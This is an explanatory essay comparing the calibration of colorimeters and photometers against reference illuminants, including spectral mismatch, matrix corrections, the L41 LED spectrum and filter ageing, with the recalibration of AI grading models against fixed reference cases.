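# Recalibrating AI evaluation tools against fixed reference cases: a comparison with colorimeters and their ageing filters

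## What calibration is, and how an AI evaluation resembles an instrument

Calibration is comparing an instrument's readings with known values so that its users can interpret later readings. Laboratories calibrate scales, thermometers and light meters before relying on them, and recalibrate them later because instruments change. For example, a colorimeter measures the colour of light through coloured filters. As the filters age, its readings shift, and users eventually have to compare it with a reference lamp again.

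People who test AI systems also depend on tools that produce readings. They put a set of questions to a system, and a program, a human grader or a second AI model turns the answers into a score. Developers often check such a tool against human graders when they build it. They much less often recheck it later against fixed reference cases, although the grading model and the questions can both change. The comparison with colorimeters helps show what a recheck would involve, but it is easy to take too far because an answer to a question is not much like a beam of light.

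### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrology is the science of measurement. Its standard dictionary is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which a joint committee of eight international bodies wrote and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reissued in 2012. The definitions are dense, but the example of a kitchen scale makes them easier to follow.

Suppose a cook checks an electronic scale with two steel weights, of 500 g and 1,000 g, each with a certificate that gives its mass to within a tenth of a gram. The scale reads 506 for the first weight and 1,012 for the second. This comparison is the first step of a calibration. The second step is to work out how to convert a reading to a mass. The scale reads 1.2% high, so the cook divides each reading by 1.012, and a bag of flour that reads 253 g has a mass of 250 g. OIML defines **calibration** as these two steps,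 carried out under specified conditions and with uncertainties attached, and notes that people often mistake the first step for the whole. Calibration does not change the scale, which still reads 253 with the flour on it.

**Adjustment** changes the instrument. If the cook runs the scale's set-up routine until the 500 g weight reads 500, that is an adjustment. Calibration has to come first, because the cook needs to know the size of the error to correct it, and the scale usually needs calibrating again afterwards. In everyday speech, people treat the two as the same thing, which does little harm in a kitchen but more with AI graders. An engineer who rewrites a grading prompt until the model agrees with human graders has made an adjustment, and does not yet know how the new version performs on fresh cases.

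**Verification** means providing objective evidence that an item meets a stated requirement. If the maker promises readings within 5 g at 500 g, this scale fails by a gram. Validation also requires that the stated requirement suit the intended use. An error of 5 g hardly matters for bread flour but matters a great deal for saffron. OIML gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may separately validate for human serum.

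**Uncertainty** describes the spread of values that someone could attribute to the measured thing, given the information at hand. If repeated weighings of the flour read 252, 253 and 254, the cook should report 250 g give or take a gram or so. Uncertainty also includes the doubt in the reference weights and in any correction. Metrologists still argue about the wording of the definition. According to the minutes of the *28th Meeting* (2026) of JCGM, the joint committee behind the vocabulary, its working groups could not agree on a proposal to define uncertainty simply as the doubt that remains after a measurement, and the draft of the next edition kept the old definition.

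The cook's trust in the steel weights rests on **traceability**. The laboratory that certified the weights compared them with better ones, which another laboratory had compared with a national standard, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram. A result is traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference. Each calibration adds uncertainty, so the total grows on the way down to the kitchen. OIML warns that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose, or contain a mistake.

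Half a year later the same 500 g weight reads 509. The old correction would now turn a true 500 g into 503 g. If the weight is undamaged and the kitchen no colder than before, the scale has **drifted**. The term covers only changes in the instrument's own properties, not changes in the thing being weighed or the effects of recognised outside influences such as temperature. The steel weight is needed to detect drift, because a cook with only a bag of flour could not tell whether a higher reading meant that the scale had changed or that the bag was fuller.

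### A colorimeter and an AI judge

Light from a lamp or a screen is a mixture of wavelengths, and human colour vision reduces that mixture to three responses. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) published three curves that describe how a standard observer matches colours. Multiplying a light's spectrum by each curve and summing the products over all wavelengths gives three numbers, X, Y and Z. Two lights with the same three numbers look alike to the standard observer under the same viewing conditions, even if their spectra differ. A colorimeter estimates these numbers directly, using light sensors behind coloured filters. Each filter is chosen so that the filter and sensor together respond to the wavelengths roughly as one of the curves specifies, and the sensor's current gives the sum. No real filter follows its curve exactly, and this spectral mismatch causes an error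 that depends on the spectrum of the light.

An evaluation suite is a set of test items together with the software, prompts and graders that turn a system's answers into scores. It might put 500 customer questions to a chatbot and report the share answered correctly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the word "metric" for the function that reduces performance on a set of tasks to one number, and distinguishes metrics that need a stored reference answer from those that do not. For arithmetic, a short program can compare the answer with the stored one. Grading free text takes judgement, and human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often give the question, the answer and grading instructions to a large language model (LLM), called the judge, which returns a verdict.

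*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge's errors with two numbers: its sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it fails. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If a chatbot gets 50 answers in 100 right, the judge passes 45 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, for a score of 55. If another chatbot gets 90 right, the judge passes 81 of those and 2 of the wrong ones, for a score of 83. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct these errors, because the weaker chatbot's score is too high and the stronger one's is too low. Estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity requires a calibration set, a collection of answers graded by both people and the judge, which serves the same purpose as the steel weights a cook uses to check a kitchen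 scale.

### How far the parts correspond

A reference illuminant is a light spectrum defined in a published table, such as CIE standard illuminant A, which real lamps only approximate. A reference case is a test item and an answer whose correct grade was set in advance, usually by a group of people.

| Colorimetry | AI evaluation | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and detector | Judge model and its prompt | Close | Each pair turns an input into a reading, and a change in either part can change every reading |
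| Reference illuminant | Reference case | Loose | An international table fixes the spectrum; a particular group's agreement fixes the grade |
| Sample under test | AI system under test | Close for a frozen version | The instrument meets only what the sample sends out, light or answers, but AI systems change |
| Calibration certificate | Validation report | Loose | There is no settled idea of what the report must contain |

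The references used in AI evaluation correspond only loosely to those of colorimetry, even though colour measurement also depends on people. The 1931 curves came from experiments in which a small number of observers matched lights by eye. Laboratories everywhere now use the same published tables of curves and illuminants, but nobody has made a comparable agreement about what counts as a good answer to a customer's complaint. The light of an incandescent lamp also tests a filter across the whole visible range at once, whereas one graded answer shows only how the judge handles that answer. Evaluators therefore need a collection of reference cases (called an anchor set if they keep it fixed and have the judge grade it repeatedly), and the choice of cases matters a good deal.

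A calibration certificate for a steel weight has a much narrower purpose than the documentation for an AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices and extracted 730 separate items from them. The studies used "evaluation" for anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of risks to society, and their recommendations varied accordingly.

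A more basic objection is that a judge's verdicts may not be measurements. OIML excludes nominal properties, those without magnitude, from measurement, and "correct" and "incorrect" seem to be nominal. The share of correct answers has a better claim to be a measurement, because the definition allows for counting. A rating from one to five is an ordinal quantity, like the zero-to-five scale of abdominal pain that OIML gives as an example. Its values have an order, but the differences between them have no physical meaning. Reporting an average rating of 3.7 therefore means assuming that every step on the scale is the same size.

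Colour had the same difficulty. OIML lists the colour of a paint sample as an example of a nominal property, but colorimetry measures the quantities X, Y and Z instead of "red". The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to ballot from April to July 2026. It has a new chapter on nominal properties, with entries for "examination calibration", "examination traceability" and "examination uncertainty". The draft keeps the word "measurement" for quantities but provides separate terms for pass/fail verdicts, so the objection seems to me to be more about what to call the check on a judge than whether anyone can do it.

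### Another meaning of "calibrated"

Machine-learning researchers call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration in this sense is a property of the model's confidence figures, whereas in metrology it is an operation that somebody performs. The instrument can still be quite inaccurate afterwards, as the cook's scale was.

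A judge can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. If it reports 70% confidence in every verdict and is right 70% of the time, it is calibrated in the machine-learning sense, even if nobody has worked out how its scores relate to those of human graders. An evaluator may also know exactly how a judge's scores relate to human ones when the judge reports no confidence. When machine-learning engineers "calibrate" a model, they usually alter its confidence figures, which a metrologist would call an adjustment or a correction. From here on, "calibration" has the metrologist's meaning.

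Some work on AI judges already uses calibration in this sense. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that, for most of its metrics, the ratio between human and judge scores stayed stable across the modes tested, so a simple factor, like the cook's 1.012, could convert one into the other. The factor depends on the metric and the domain. In retail conversations, human and judge scores correlated above 0.9 for both of the judges tested, which supports a straight-line correction there but is weak evidence for one in other domains. Scores can correlate highly without agreeing, just as the readings of a scale that reads 1.2% high correlate perfectly with the true weights. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, software with a similar purpose. The user has people label a random sample of the items, and the program uses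 those labels to correct the judge's averages, the intervals around them and the comparisons between systems.

### The proposal to treat AI evaluation as metrology

Proposals to borrow from metrology predate LLM judges. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) treated a benchmark, a standard test set for comparing AI systems, as a measuring instrument. Scientists in other fields report an instrument's precision (how much repeated measurements of the same thing vary) and its resolution (the smallest change it can register). AI researchers commonly compared two systems on a benchmark without saying whether the gap between them was large enough for the benchmark to detect. Welty and colleagues asked them to report precision and resolution with their results.

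Welty and colleagues used the example of WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Thirteen raters scored every pair, and another sixteen scored only 200 of them. Researchers then tested an AI system by how well its ranking of the pairs matched the ranking by average human rating. Welty and colleagues compared the ratings to the original metre rod, a standard against which others calibrate, and listed what could disturb such a standard. Giving the raters new guidelines creates a new instrument, and so does showing the pairs in a different order, since a rater who has just seen "money – laundering" may score the next pair differently. By the same reasoning, an AI judge with a reworded prompt is a new instrument, and its old calibration no longer applies.

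In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) compared AI testing to the early days of microscopy, when the scientists who used the lenses also ground them. They called for a separate discipline of "model metrology", whose members would specialise in building tests. Good tests, they argued, cover a constrained task, generate fresh examples and are easy for others to run. They distrust fixed datasets because models memorise them, and they prefer checks against explicit rules to the verdicts of LLM judges. Their objection to fixed datasets concerns the questions put to the system under test, so it doesn't rule out fixed reference cases for checking the judge. An evaluator can renew the questions every month and still keep a fixed set of graded answers for that purpose, as long as the set stays out of the judge's training data.

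*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlines a research programme that has not yet produced a working scale, and gives four reasons why AI is harder to measure than length or temperature. AI has many overlapping and poorly defined attributes, researchers have to infer most of them from indirect signs, results depend heavily on context, and the systems keep changing, sometimes in ways that nobody can observe directly. The last reason matters most for recalibration. Repeating a measurement normally tests the instrument because the object has not changed. When the AI system and the judge can both change between two test runs, researchers cannot tell from a different score alone which of them changed.

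By then the idea had reached policy documents. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists metrology for AI risk assessment as a research area and says current methods generally fall short on standardisation, repeatability and precision. Some proposals use the same vocabulary but treat the AI system as the instrument, rather than as the thing an evaluation suite measures. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that a medical AI system "measures" a patient's condition and so needs calibrating before clinical use.

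Metrologists have also taken an interest in AI. One of the JCGM working groups held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and afterwards wanted terms that both the metrology and AI communities recognise. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which keeps the country's measurement standards, offers its experience with uncertainty, traceability and standard datasets. It expects other organisations to handle the continuing assessment of AI algorithms.

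The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a list of open questions in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman. The questions include how evaluators can show that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, how far results carry over to real use, how to identify and report uncertainty, and how to validate an LLM judge. The paper notes that some published benchmark results still lack error bars. The list is explicitly incomplete, and none of its questions deals specifically with whether a validated judge continues to grade in the same way.

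## How a colorimeter is calibrated against a reference illuminant

A colorimeter has one channel for brightness and at least two more for colour. The brightness channel works the same way as a photometer, an instrument that measures how bright a light looks to people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calibrates photometers for its customers. *Photometric Calibrations* (Zong, Nadal and colleagues, 2018) describes NIST's equipment and equations, and the uncertainty of each step.

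### One filter and one detector

Light entering a photometer passes through an aperture and then a filter before reaching a silicon photodiode, which turns it into an electric current. In NIST's instruments, the filter consists of several layers of glass. The aperture is a hole whose area the laboratory has measured precisely. The area must be known because most light meters report illuminance, the amount of light that falls on each square metre, in lux. The apertures of NIST's eight standard photometers have areas of 0.1 or 0.5 cm².

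Silicon alone measures brightness badly, because it responds to invisible infrared light and gives the visible wavelengths the wrong weights. The filter and silicon together have to respond like a human eye, following a curve that the CIE published in 1924 and named V(λ), where λ is the wavelength. V(λ) peaks at 1 in the green, at 555 nanometres (nm), and falls almost to zero at the violet and red ends of the spectrum. One watt of light at 555 nm therefore counts as 683 lumens, while one watt of red light at 650 nm, where V(λ) is about 0.11, counts as only 73. The curve describes vision in fairly bright conditions. In near darkness the eye is most sensitive at 507 nm, but photometers nearly always use V(λ).

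In 1931 the CIE made V(λ) one of its three colour-matching functions, the one that gives Y. The Y channel of a colorimeter is therefore a photometer, and what follows applies to both colorimeters and photometers.

### The responsivity equation

To convert the current into lux, a user needs to know the photometer's responsivity, which is how much current it produces for a given amount of light. Since no filter is perfect, the responsivity depends on the spectrum of the light, so a calibration has to specify a spectrum. By convention, this is the spectrum of CIE standard illuminant A.

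Illuminant A represents the light of a typical tungsten-filament lamp. Its spectrum is that of an ideal glowing body at about 2,856 K, which is weak in the blue and grows steadily stronger towards the red. The draft ISO/CIE standard *Colorimetry* (2021) gives the definition of the spectrum precedence over that of the lamp, because someone may later build a better lamp. In 1931 the CIE gave the temperature as 2,848 K, using the value then accepted for a constant in Planck's law of thermal radiation. Physicists have since revised the constant, and the CIE has changed the stated temperature to keep the spectrum the same.

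With A(λ) for the spectrum of illuminant A, the responsivity R is:

R = ∫ A(λ) s(λ) dλ ÷ [683 × ∫ A(λ) V(λ) dλ]

s(λ) is the current that the photometer produces per watt of light at each wavelength. The integral sign means multiplying the two curves, wavelength by wavelength, and adding up the products. The top line gives the current that illuminant A would produce, and the bottom line gives the lumens that would produce it, so R is in amperes per lumen. Doubling the illuminant's brightness would double both lines and leave R unchanged. Multiplying R by the area of the aperture converts it to amperes per lux, and the user can divide any later current by that figure to get the illuminance.

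NIST finds R for its own standard photometers by measuring s(λ) every 5 nm with narrow beams of nearly single-wavelength light and taking A(λ) and V(λ) from the published tables. This part of the calibration does not need a perfect illuminant A because it uses only the illuminant's tabulated values.

### Spectral mismatch

If s(λ) had the same shape as V(λ), the responsivity would be the same for every light, so the choice of illuminant would not matter. To see what happens when the shapes differ, suppose visible light came in only three bands and a filter let through twice as much blue light as it should.

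| Band | V (correct weight) | s (this detector's weight) | Light from a filament lamp | Light from a white LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 | 3 |
| Green | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 3 |
| Red | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 | 2 |

The correct total for the lamp is 1 × 0.04 + 3 × 1.00 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.54, but the detector gives 3.58. A laboratory that calibrates the detector on the lamp will tell the user to multiply each reading by 3.54/3.58, which corrects the reading for the lamp. The correct total for the white LED is 3.32, but the detector gives 3.44. The calibration reduces this to 3.40, still about 2.5% too high. The lamp emits so little blue light that calibrating on it barely reveals the fault in the filter.

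To correct such errors, Zong and colleagues use a spectral mismatch correction factor, F. With T(λ) for the spectrum of the light under test, it is:

F = [∫ A(λ) s(λ) dλ ÷ ∫ A(λ) V(λ) dλ] × [∫ T(λ) V(λ) dλ ÷ ∫ T(λ) s(λ) dλ]

The first bracket undoes the calibration on illuminant A, and the second replaces it with one for the test light. In the example, F is (3.58/3.54) × (3.32/3.44) = 0.976, and multiplying the reading of 3.40 by F gives the correct 3.32. Only the shapes of the curves matter, because constant factors cancel. For ordinary filament lamps, F stays close to 1. NIST's formula for one of its photometers gives a correction of about half a percent for a lamp at 2,000 K and almost none near 2,856 K.

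A manufacturer does not know which lights its customers will measure, and so cannot supply F in advance. Data sheets instead give an index, f₁′, that summarises how far the detector's curve is from V(λ):

f₁′ = ∫ |s*(λ) − V(λ)| dλ ÷ ∫ V(λ) dλ

The curve s*(λ) is s(λ) scaled so that the detector reads illuminant A correctly. The vertical bars mean that errors in either direction count as positive, so they cannot cancel. A perfect filter scores zero, the detector in the example scores 4.5%, and NIST's standard photometers score between 1.8% and 7%.

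A detector's error depends on the light it measures, so an f₁′ of 4.5% does not mean an error of 4.5%. The detector in the example reads the white LED 2.5% too high, but it would read a pure red LED about 1% too low and a pure blue one at almost twice the true value. The international standard for light meters, ISO/CIE's *Characterization of the performance of illuminance meters and luminance meters* (2014), warns that such indices do not describe errors directly and that users cannot correct readings with them. A lower f₁′ usually means smaller errors, so the index is useful for choosing a meter.

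An AI judge can have a similar fault. One that agrees with human graders on short factual answers may score long, fluent ones too highly, and a calibration set made up mostly of short answers would hardly show it. Wavelength is a single scale, so an optical laboratory can measure its detector's response all the way along it. Answers vary in far more ways than anyone could list, so an evaluator cannot compute a factor like F from first principles. In practice, the evaluator can instead calibrate the judge on answers that resemble those it will grade.

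### From optical power to a customer's meter

NIST's chain of calibrations begins with a cryogenic radiometer, which measures the power of a laser beam in watts. Liquid helium cools the radiometer to 5 K, so that even a weak beam warms it measurably. An electric heater then produces the same warming, and the electrical power this takes, which is easy to measure accurately, equals the power of the beam. NIST uses the radiometer to calibrate silicon detectors at several laser wavelengths. It then compares its standard photometers with those detectors to find the photometers' spectral responsivity, s(λ), and from that calculates their responsivity under illuminant A. Finally, it compares customers' meters with the standard photometers.

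Laboratories usually state the uncertainty at each link as an expanded uncertainty with k = 2. They estimate a standard uncertainty, which works like a standard deviation, and then double it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within the doubled range about 95% of the time.

| Link in the chain | Quantity | Expanded uncertainty (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cryogenic radiometer | Optical power | 0.02% |
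| Comparison of detectors at each wavelength | Current per watt | 0.22% |
| Standard photometers, for illuminant A | Current per lux | 0.37% |
| Standard photometers in front of a real lamp | Illuminance | about 0.4% |
| Customer's meter | Reading per lux | about 0.5% |

Most of the increase in uncertainty comes early, in the conversion from watts to lux. One of the larger contributions arises because the wavelength measurements use a 1 mm wide beam that strikes the middle of the aperture, while in ordinary use light fills the whole aperture. The staff map the response across the aperture and correct for the difference, which leaves a standard uncertainty of 0.10%.

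Later links add less than their full uncertainty to the total, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a typical customer's photometer, the illuminance contributes a standard uncertainty of about 0.21%, and the comparison itself, including alignment and stray light, contributes 0.15%. The combined uncertainty is 0.26%, and doubling this gives the 0.5% in the table.

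A customer's meter goes through these steps:

1. The staff inspect the meter and establish its reference plane, the surface from which they will measure distances.
2. They align the lamp socket with a laser, and then mount a check lamp, whose only purpose is to show whether the bench is working as usual. Three standard photometers measure it, and the result must lie within 0.2% of its running average.
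3. They run a 1,000-watt lamp at 2,856 K, and the three standard photometers measure the illuminance at a point about 3.5 m away.
4. They put the customer's meter at the same point and record its reading, usually within five minutes, while another detector watches the lamp for changes.
5. They usually repeat the comparison at a second distance, which gives a different illuminance.
6. They report the meter's error at each level, and leave the meter as it is unless the customer asks for an adjustment.

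The customer receives a calibration factor to multiply the meter's readings by. The factor can differ between light levels, often because the maker has put the reference plane in the wrong place. Zong and colleagues describe a meter whose factor is 0.999 at 300 lux and 1.005 at 3,000 lux, and they add this inconsistency to the uncertainty.

The lamp in step 3 doesn't need a certified brightness. The standard photometers measure its light during the calibration, so it only has to stay steady for a few minutes and have roughly the right spectrum. Before 1992, NIST's candela, the unit of luminous intensity, was based on lamps and a glowing cavity at the melting point of gold. The switch to detectors, together with a 1990 revision of the international temperature scale, made NIST's candela about 0.6% larger, so an unchanged lamp measured about 0.6% dimmer. Anyone comparing readings from before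 and after such a change has to know which version of the reference each one used.

Laboratories can disagree even when their stated uncertainties are small. NIST staff estimated every component of the 0.37% uncertainty budget from earlier data, specifications and experience, not directly from the spread of repeated readings. National laboratories therefore also compare their results with one another. In a 1998 comparison, NIST's candela was within 0.12% of the international reference value, while different countries' candelas varied within about ±1%.

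The figures in the table describe the service as of 2018. In June 2019, NIST opened a more automated laboratory, which needs half as many staff, according to *Brighter future for LEDs* (2019). *NIST upgrades LED calibration lab*, in the trade publication Compound Semiconductor, reported that the new laboratory cut uncertainties for lamp brightness to about a third of their previous 0.5% to 1.0%.

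Even the smaller figure applies only to the light used in the calibration. The meter in the three-band example could come back from NIST with an uncertainty of 0.5% and still read a white LED 2.5% too high. Customers can ask NIST to measure s(λ) for their meter and calculate F for a particular light, but they have to supply that light's spectrum.

### Calibrating for colour with a matrix

A colorimeter also needs channels that approximate the other two colour-matching functions, x̄(λ) and z̄(λ), which give X and Z. The x̄(λ) curve peaks in both the blue and the red, so designers often use two filters for it. Dividing X and Y by X + Y + Z gives the chromaticity coordinates, x and y, which describe a light's colour separately from its brightness.

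Accurate colour measurement requires precise filters. Boher, Leroux and colleagues (2012) describe keeping x and y within 0.003 of their correct values as moderate accuracy. In *Color accuracy of imaging using color filters*, they calculated that this requires each channel to match its curve to better than 1% at every wavelength where the curve is above a tenth of its peak.

Boher and colleagues also tested a colorimeter with five filters, chosen because its match was not very good. They placed coloured filters in front of a fluorescent backlight to make eleven colours, and compared the colorimeter's readings with those of a reference instrument. With a standard calibration, the brightness of white was only 0.2% too low, but that of blue was 13.5% too low. The chromaticity errors ranged from 0.0016 for cyan to 0.0168 for one of the greens. They then recalculated the calibration for each colour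 from its spectrum, much as F does for a photometer. The largest chromaticity error fell to 0.0019, and the error in the brightness of blue to 0.2%. When they described the spectra more coarsely, the errors grew but mostly stayed well below those of the standard calibration.

This correction requires the spectrum of every colour, and anyone who can measure spectra has less need of a colorimeter. People who measure screens can use a shortcut, because a conventional colour screen makes all its colours by mixing three primaries, red, green and blue, each with its own fixed spectrum. The shortcut is to find a matrix, a table of nine numbers that converts the colorimeter's X, Y and Z into more accurate values. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Obtaining Colorimetric Data from a Visual Display Unit* (2022) sets out this method for several types of display.

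In the simplest version, the user shows each primary in turn and measures it with both the colorimeter and a more accurate reference instrument. The colorimeter's three sets of readings form the columns of a matrix M, and the reference readings form the columns of a matrix N. The correction matrix is then:

C = N M⁻¹

Multiplying any column of M by C gives the corresponding column of N, so C corrects the readings for the three primaries exactly. It also corrects every mixture of them. If a colour contains half the full amount of red and a quarter of the full amount of green, each instrument's reading is half its reading for red plus a quarter of its reading for green. The method works even with quite poor filters, provided that the colorimeter responds in proportion to the light and the screen adds its primaries together. Some screens do so only approximately, for instance because a little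 light leaks through when they should be black.

A screen's brightness may change between the two instruments' measurements. NIST's four-colour method, which NIST's *Colorimetry of Displays* traces to a 1997 paper by Ohno and Hardis, avoids most of this problem by fitting the matrix to chromaticities, which do not depend on overall brightness. The chromaticities of the three primaries do not determine how much of each goes into a mixture, so the user also measures white as the fourth colour.

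Ohno and Brown, in *Four-Color Matrix Method for Correction of Tristimulus Colorimeters Part 2*, report that the method works well for cathode-ray tubes, then study how differences in spectrum affect its accuracy on liquid-crystal and other displays. A matrix fitted to one screen can introduce errors on another with a different spectrum. Suppose that the Y filter lets through twice as much light as it should at 450 nm, and the correct amount at 470 nm. If a screen's blue primary is at 450 nm, a matrix fitted to that screen will halve blue's contribution to the Y reading. On a second screen, with its blue primary at 470 nm, that contribution was already correct, so the same matrix makes it half what it should be.

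No single nine-number matrix can remove this problem for all screens. With imperfect filters, two lights with different true values of X, Y and Z can give the same three readings, and a matrix turns identical readings into identical results. This ambiguity does not normally arise on a single screen, because the three readings determine how much of each primary is present. ASTM therefore describes its matrix as an optimisation for a particular display, which gives better accuracy there than the manufacturer's more general calibration. Boher and colleagues, who wanted a colorimeter that would measure any light, found matrix calibration very unstable when the filters matched poorly and much more stable when they matched well.

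Some designs fall between these two aims. In *Matrix-based color measurement corrections*, Eppeldauer, Kosztyan and Schanda (2012) added a fifth channel to a colorimeter and chose matrices that minimised the mismatch for several selected light sources. NIST reports that, with corrections for six sources, its reference colorimeter measures LEDs, including blue and red ones, with colour errors about 20 times smaller. NIST also calibrates this instrument against detectors, because calibrations against lamps became more uncertain as the lamps aged.

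Evaluators who correct an AI judge's scores also have to choose between a narrow correction and a general one. A correction fitted to one chatbot's answers may work very well for that chatbot but make another's scores less accurate.

### A reference spectrum for LED lighting

Illuminant A was a sensible reference when most electric light came from hot filaments. A typical white LED is a blue LED with a coating that converts part of its light to longer wavelengths, so its spectrum has a narrow peak in the blue and a broad hump from green to red. People now often use photometers calibrated on illuminant A to measure this kind of light, which has increased mismatch errors. Ikonen (2024), in *Recent advances and perspectives in photometry in the era of LED lighting*, also points out that suitable filament lamps may become harder to buy as people stop using them for lighting.

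White LEDs range from yellowish to bluish, so replacing illuminant A with an LED spectrum means choosing which one to use. PhotoLED, an EU-funded project coordinated by the Finnish research centre VTT, used statistics to make the choice. According to EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, the project calculated the mismatch errors that photometers would make on 1,516 LED sources if calibrated on illuminant A, and then if calibrated on an LED spectrum with a colour temperature of 4,103 K. Ikonen reports that all the candidate LED spectra generally reduced the errors on LED products, and that one at about 4,100 K was the most suitable. It also works well for photometers that measure daylight.

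In the three-band example, a detector calibrated on the white LED in the table reads that LED correctly. A bluer LED, with 4, 3 and 1.5 units in the three bands, comes out 1.2% too high instead of 3.7%, but the filament lamp now comes out 2.4% too low. The new reference moves the largest errors away from the lights that people measure most often, but the filter is still as faulty as before.

The CIE published the spectrum in February 2023 under the name L41. CIE's *LED Reference Spectrum for Photometer Calibration* (2023) recommends it as a complement to illuminant A, and the CIE provides it as a table from 360 to 830 nm in steps of 1 nm. Within two months the German manufacturer Gigahertz-Optik was advertising a matching lamp in the product notice *LED Calibration Standard* (2023). Ikonen notes that LED lamps whose spectra differ somewhat from L41 would still reduce the mismatch compared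 with filament lamps. The LED lamps are also robust and stable, although in early 2024 an international comparison of their performance was still to come.

EURAMET expects laboratories to use L41 alongside illuminant A and says that L41 may eventually replace it. *Evaluation of different general V(λ) mismatch indices of photometers* (Krüger, Ferrero and colleagues, 2022) considers replacement very likely. It also tests whether f₁′ would need a new definition for LED lighting. Some alternatives did slightly better in some cases, but none was better in general, and the paper recommends keeping the existing definition.

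Formal adoption has been slow. The 2014 ISO/CIE standard for light meters is still current in 2026, and it requires calibration with a filament lamp at 2,856 K. A CIE committee is revising it in response to a 2019 review. The German standards body DIN dates the start of the revision to June 2021 and lists it as an approved work item, an early stage in developing an ISO standard. A laboratory that follows the published standard therefore still uses illuminant A, but can offer calibration on L41 as an extra.

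## How filters and reference lamps change with age

A calibration describes an instrument on the day it was calibrated, but the filter and detector keep changing afterwards, and so do the lamps that laboratories use as references. A good photometer in a laboratory drifts by about a tenth of a percent a year. Instruments kept outdoors can drift by several percent, and often lose much more of their response to some colours of light than to others.

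### Fading, clouding and shifting

A dye colours a filter by absorbing part of the spectrum. Light and air gradually break down the dye molecules, which then stop absorbing, so the filter lets through light it should block. Many older colorimeters for computer screens had dye-printed filters. In *Monitor Calibration Longevity*, the Australian retailer Image Science estimates from experience that these instruments stayed accurate for about three years, and that newer ones without dyes last at least ten. It gives no measurements, so these figures are only a rough guide.

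Coloured glass lasts longer because its colour comes from substances melted into the glass, but it can still darken. *Optical Filter Glass*, a guide from the manufacturer SCHOTT, describes solarization, a permanent loss of transmission after long exposure to strong ultraviolet light. Shorter wavelengths do more damage. According to *Solarization of Optical Filter Glass*, most glasses are immune to solarization, while plastics are more susceptible.

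Moisture attacks the surface of the glass. At first it leaves a slightly cloudy residue, which a polishing compound can remove, but warm, humid air may eventually ruin the polished surface. SCHOTT sorts its glasses into four groups by how well they resist moisture. The most resistant change only under extreme conditions, such as hundreds of hours at 85 °C and 85% relative humidity. The least resistant can change after several months of ordinary storage, and SCHOTT recommends a protective coating for them. The glasses layered in a V(λ) filter may differ considerably in their resistance.

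Interference filters, also called dichroic filters, are stacks of very thin transparent layers. Light reflects at each boundary between layers, and the reflections reinforce or cancel one another depending on the wavelength. These filters contain no colouring, so they cannot fade, but the wavelengths they transmit depend on the thickness of the layers and on how fast light travels through them. If moisture seeps into porous layers, for instance, the whole transmission curve shifts.

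*Long term stability of the spectral responsivity of filter radiometers* (Hartmann, 2004) reports on nine instruments at the PTB, Germany's national metrology institute. Hartmann tracked the four with coloured glass filters for about seven years and the five with interference filters for up to ten. Total responsivity changed by no more than a few parts in a thousand, but the central wavelength of the interference filters rose steadily by some tens of picometres a year (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre).

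At 50 picometres a year, the shift would reach half a nanometre in ten years. Cromer, Eppeldauer and colleagues (1996), in *The NIST Detector-Based Luminous Intensity Scale*, calculated that an error of 1 nm in the wavelength scale would change the calibration of NIST's photometers by 0.69% for a filament lamp. If a photometer's whole response curve moved half a nanometre towards the red, its reading of such a lamp would rise by about half that, 0.35%, because the lamp emits more light at longer wavelengths. Its reading would fall for a light that emits less at longer wavelengths.

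The photodiode behind the filter ages as well. Werner and Meindl, in *Temporal instability of photodiodes in the UV*, report five rounds of calibration over five years on nine of the PTB's reference detectors. In their examples, detectors made from silicon photodiodes lost between 0.2% and 0.3% of their ultraviolet response each year, while a detector of another type showed no measurable drift at 280 nm. The losses were linear over time and did not depend on how often staff used a detector. Werner and Meindl also cite an international comparison in which detectors drifted at wavelengths below 550 nm, which includes all blue light.

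### Changes that reverse when the instrument cools

Filters and photodiodes also respond differently when warm, but this effect disappears when they cool, so it does not count as drift. To measure it, Cromer and colleagues left photometers overnight in a heated foam box, then lit them with a filament lamp while monitoring the lamp for changes with a temperature-controlled detector.

The photometers' responsivity fell by 0.049% to 0.088% for each degree Celsius of warming, depending on the filter's supplier. The photodiodes alone changed by less than 0.03% per degree at visible wavelengths, so the filters probably cause most of the effect. For the photometers most sensitive to temperature, a 5 °C warmer room lowers the reading by 0.44%, about as much as four years of ordinary drift. A laboratory that calibrated such an instrument one winter and again the next summer, without recording the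 temperature, could easily mistake the effect of a warmer room for ageing.

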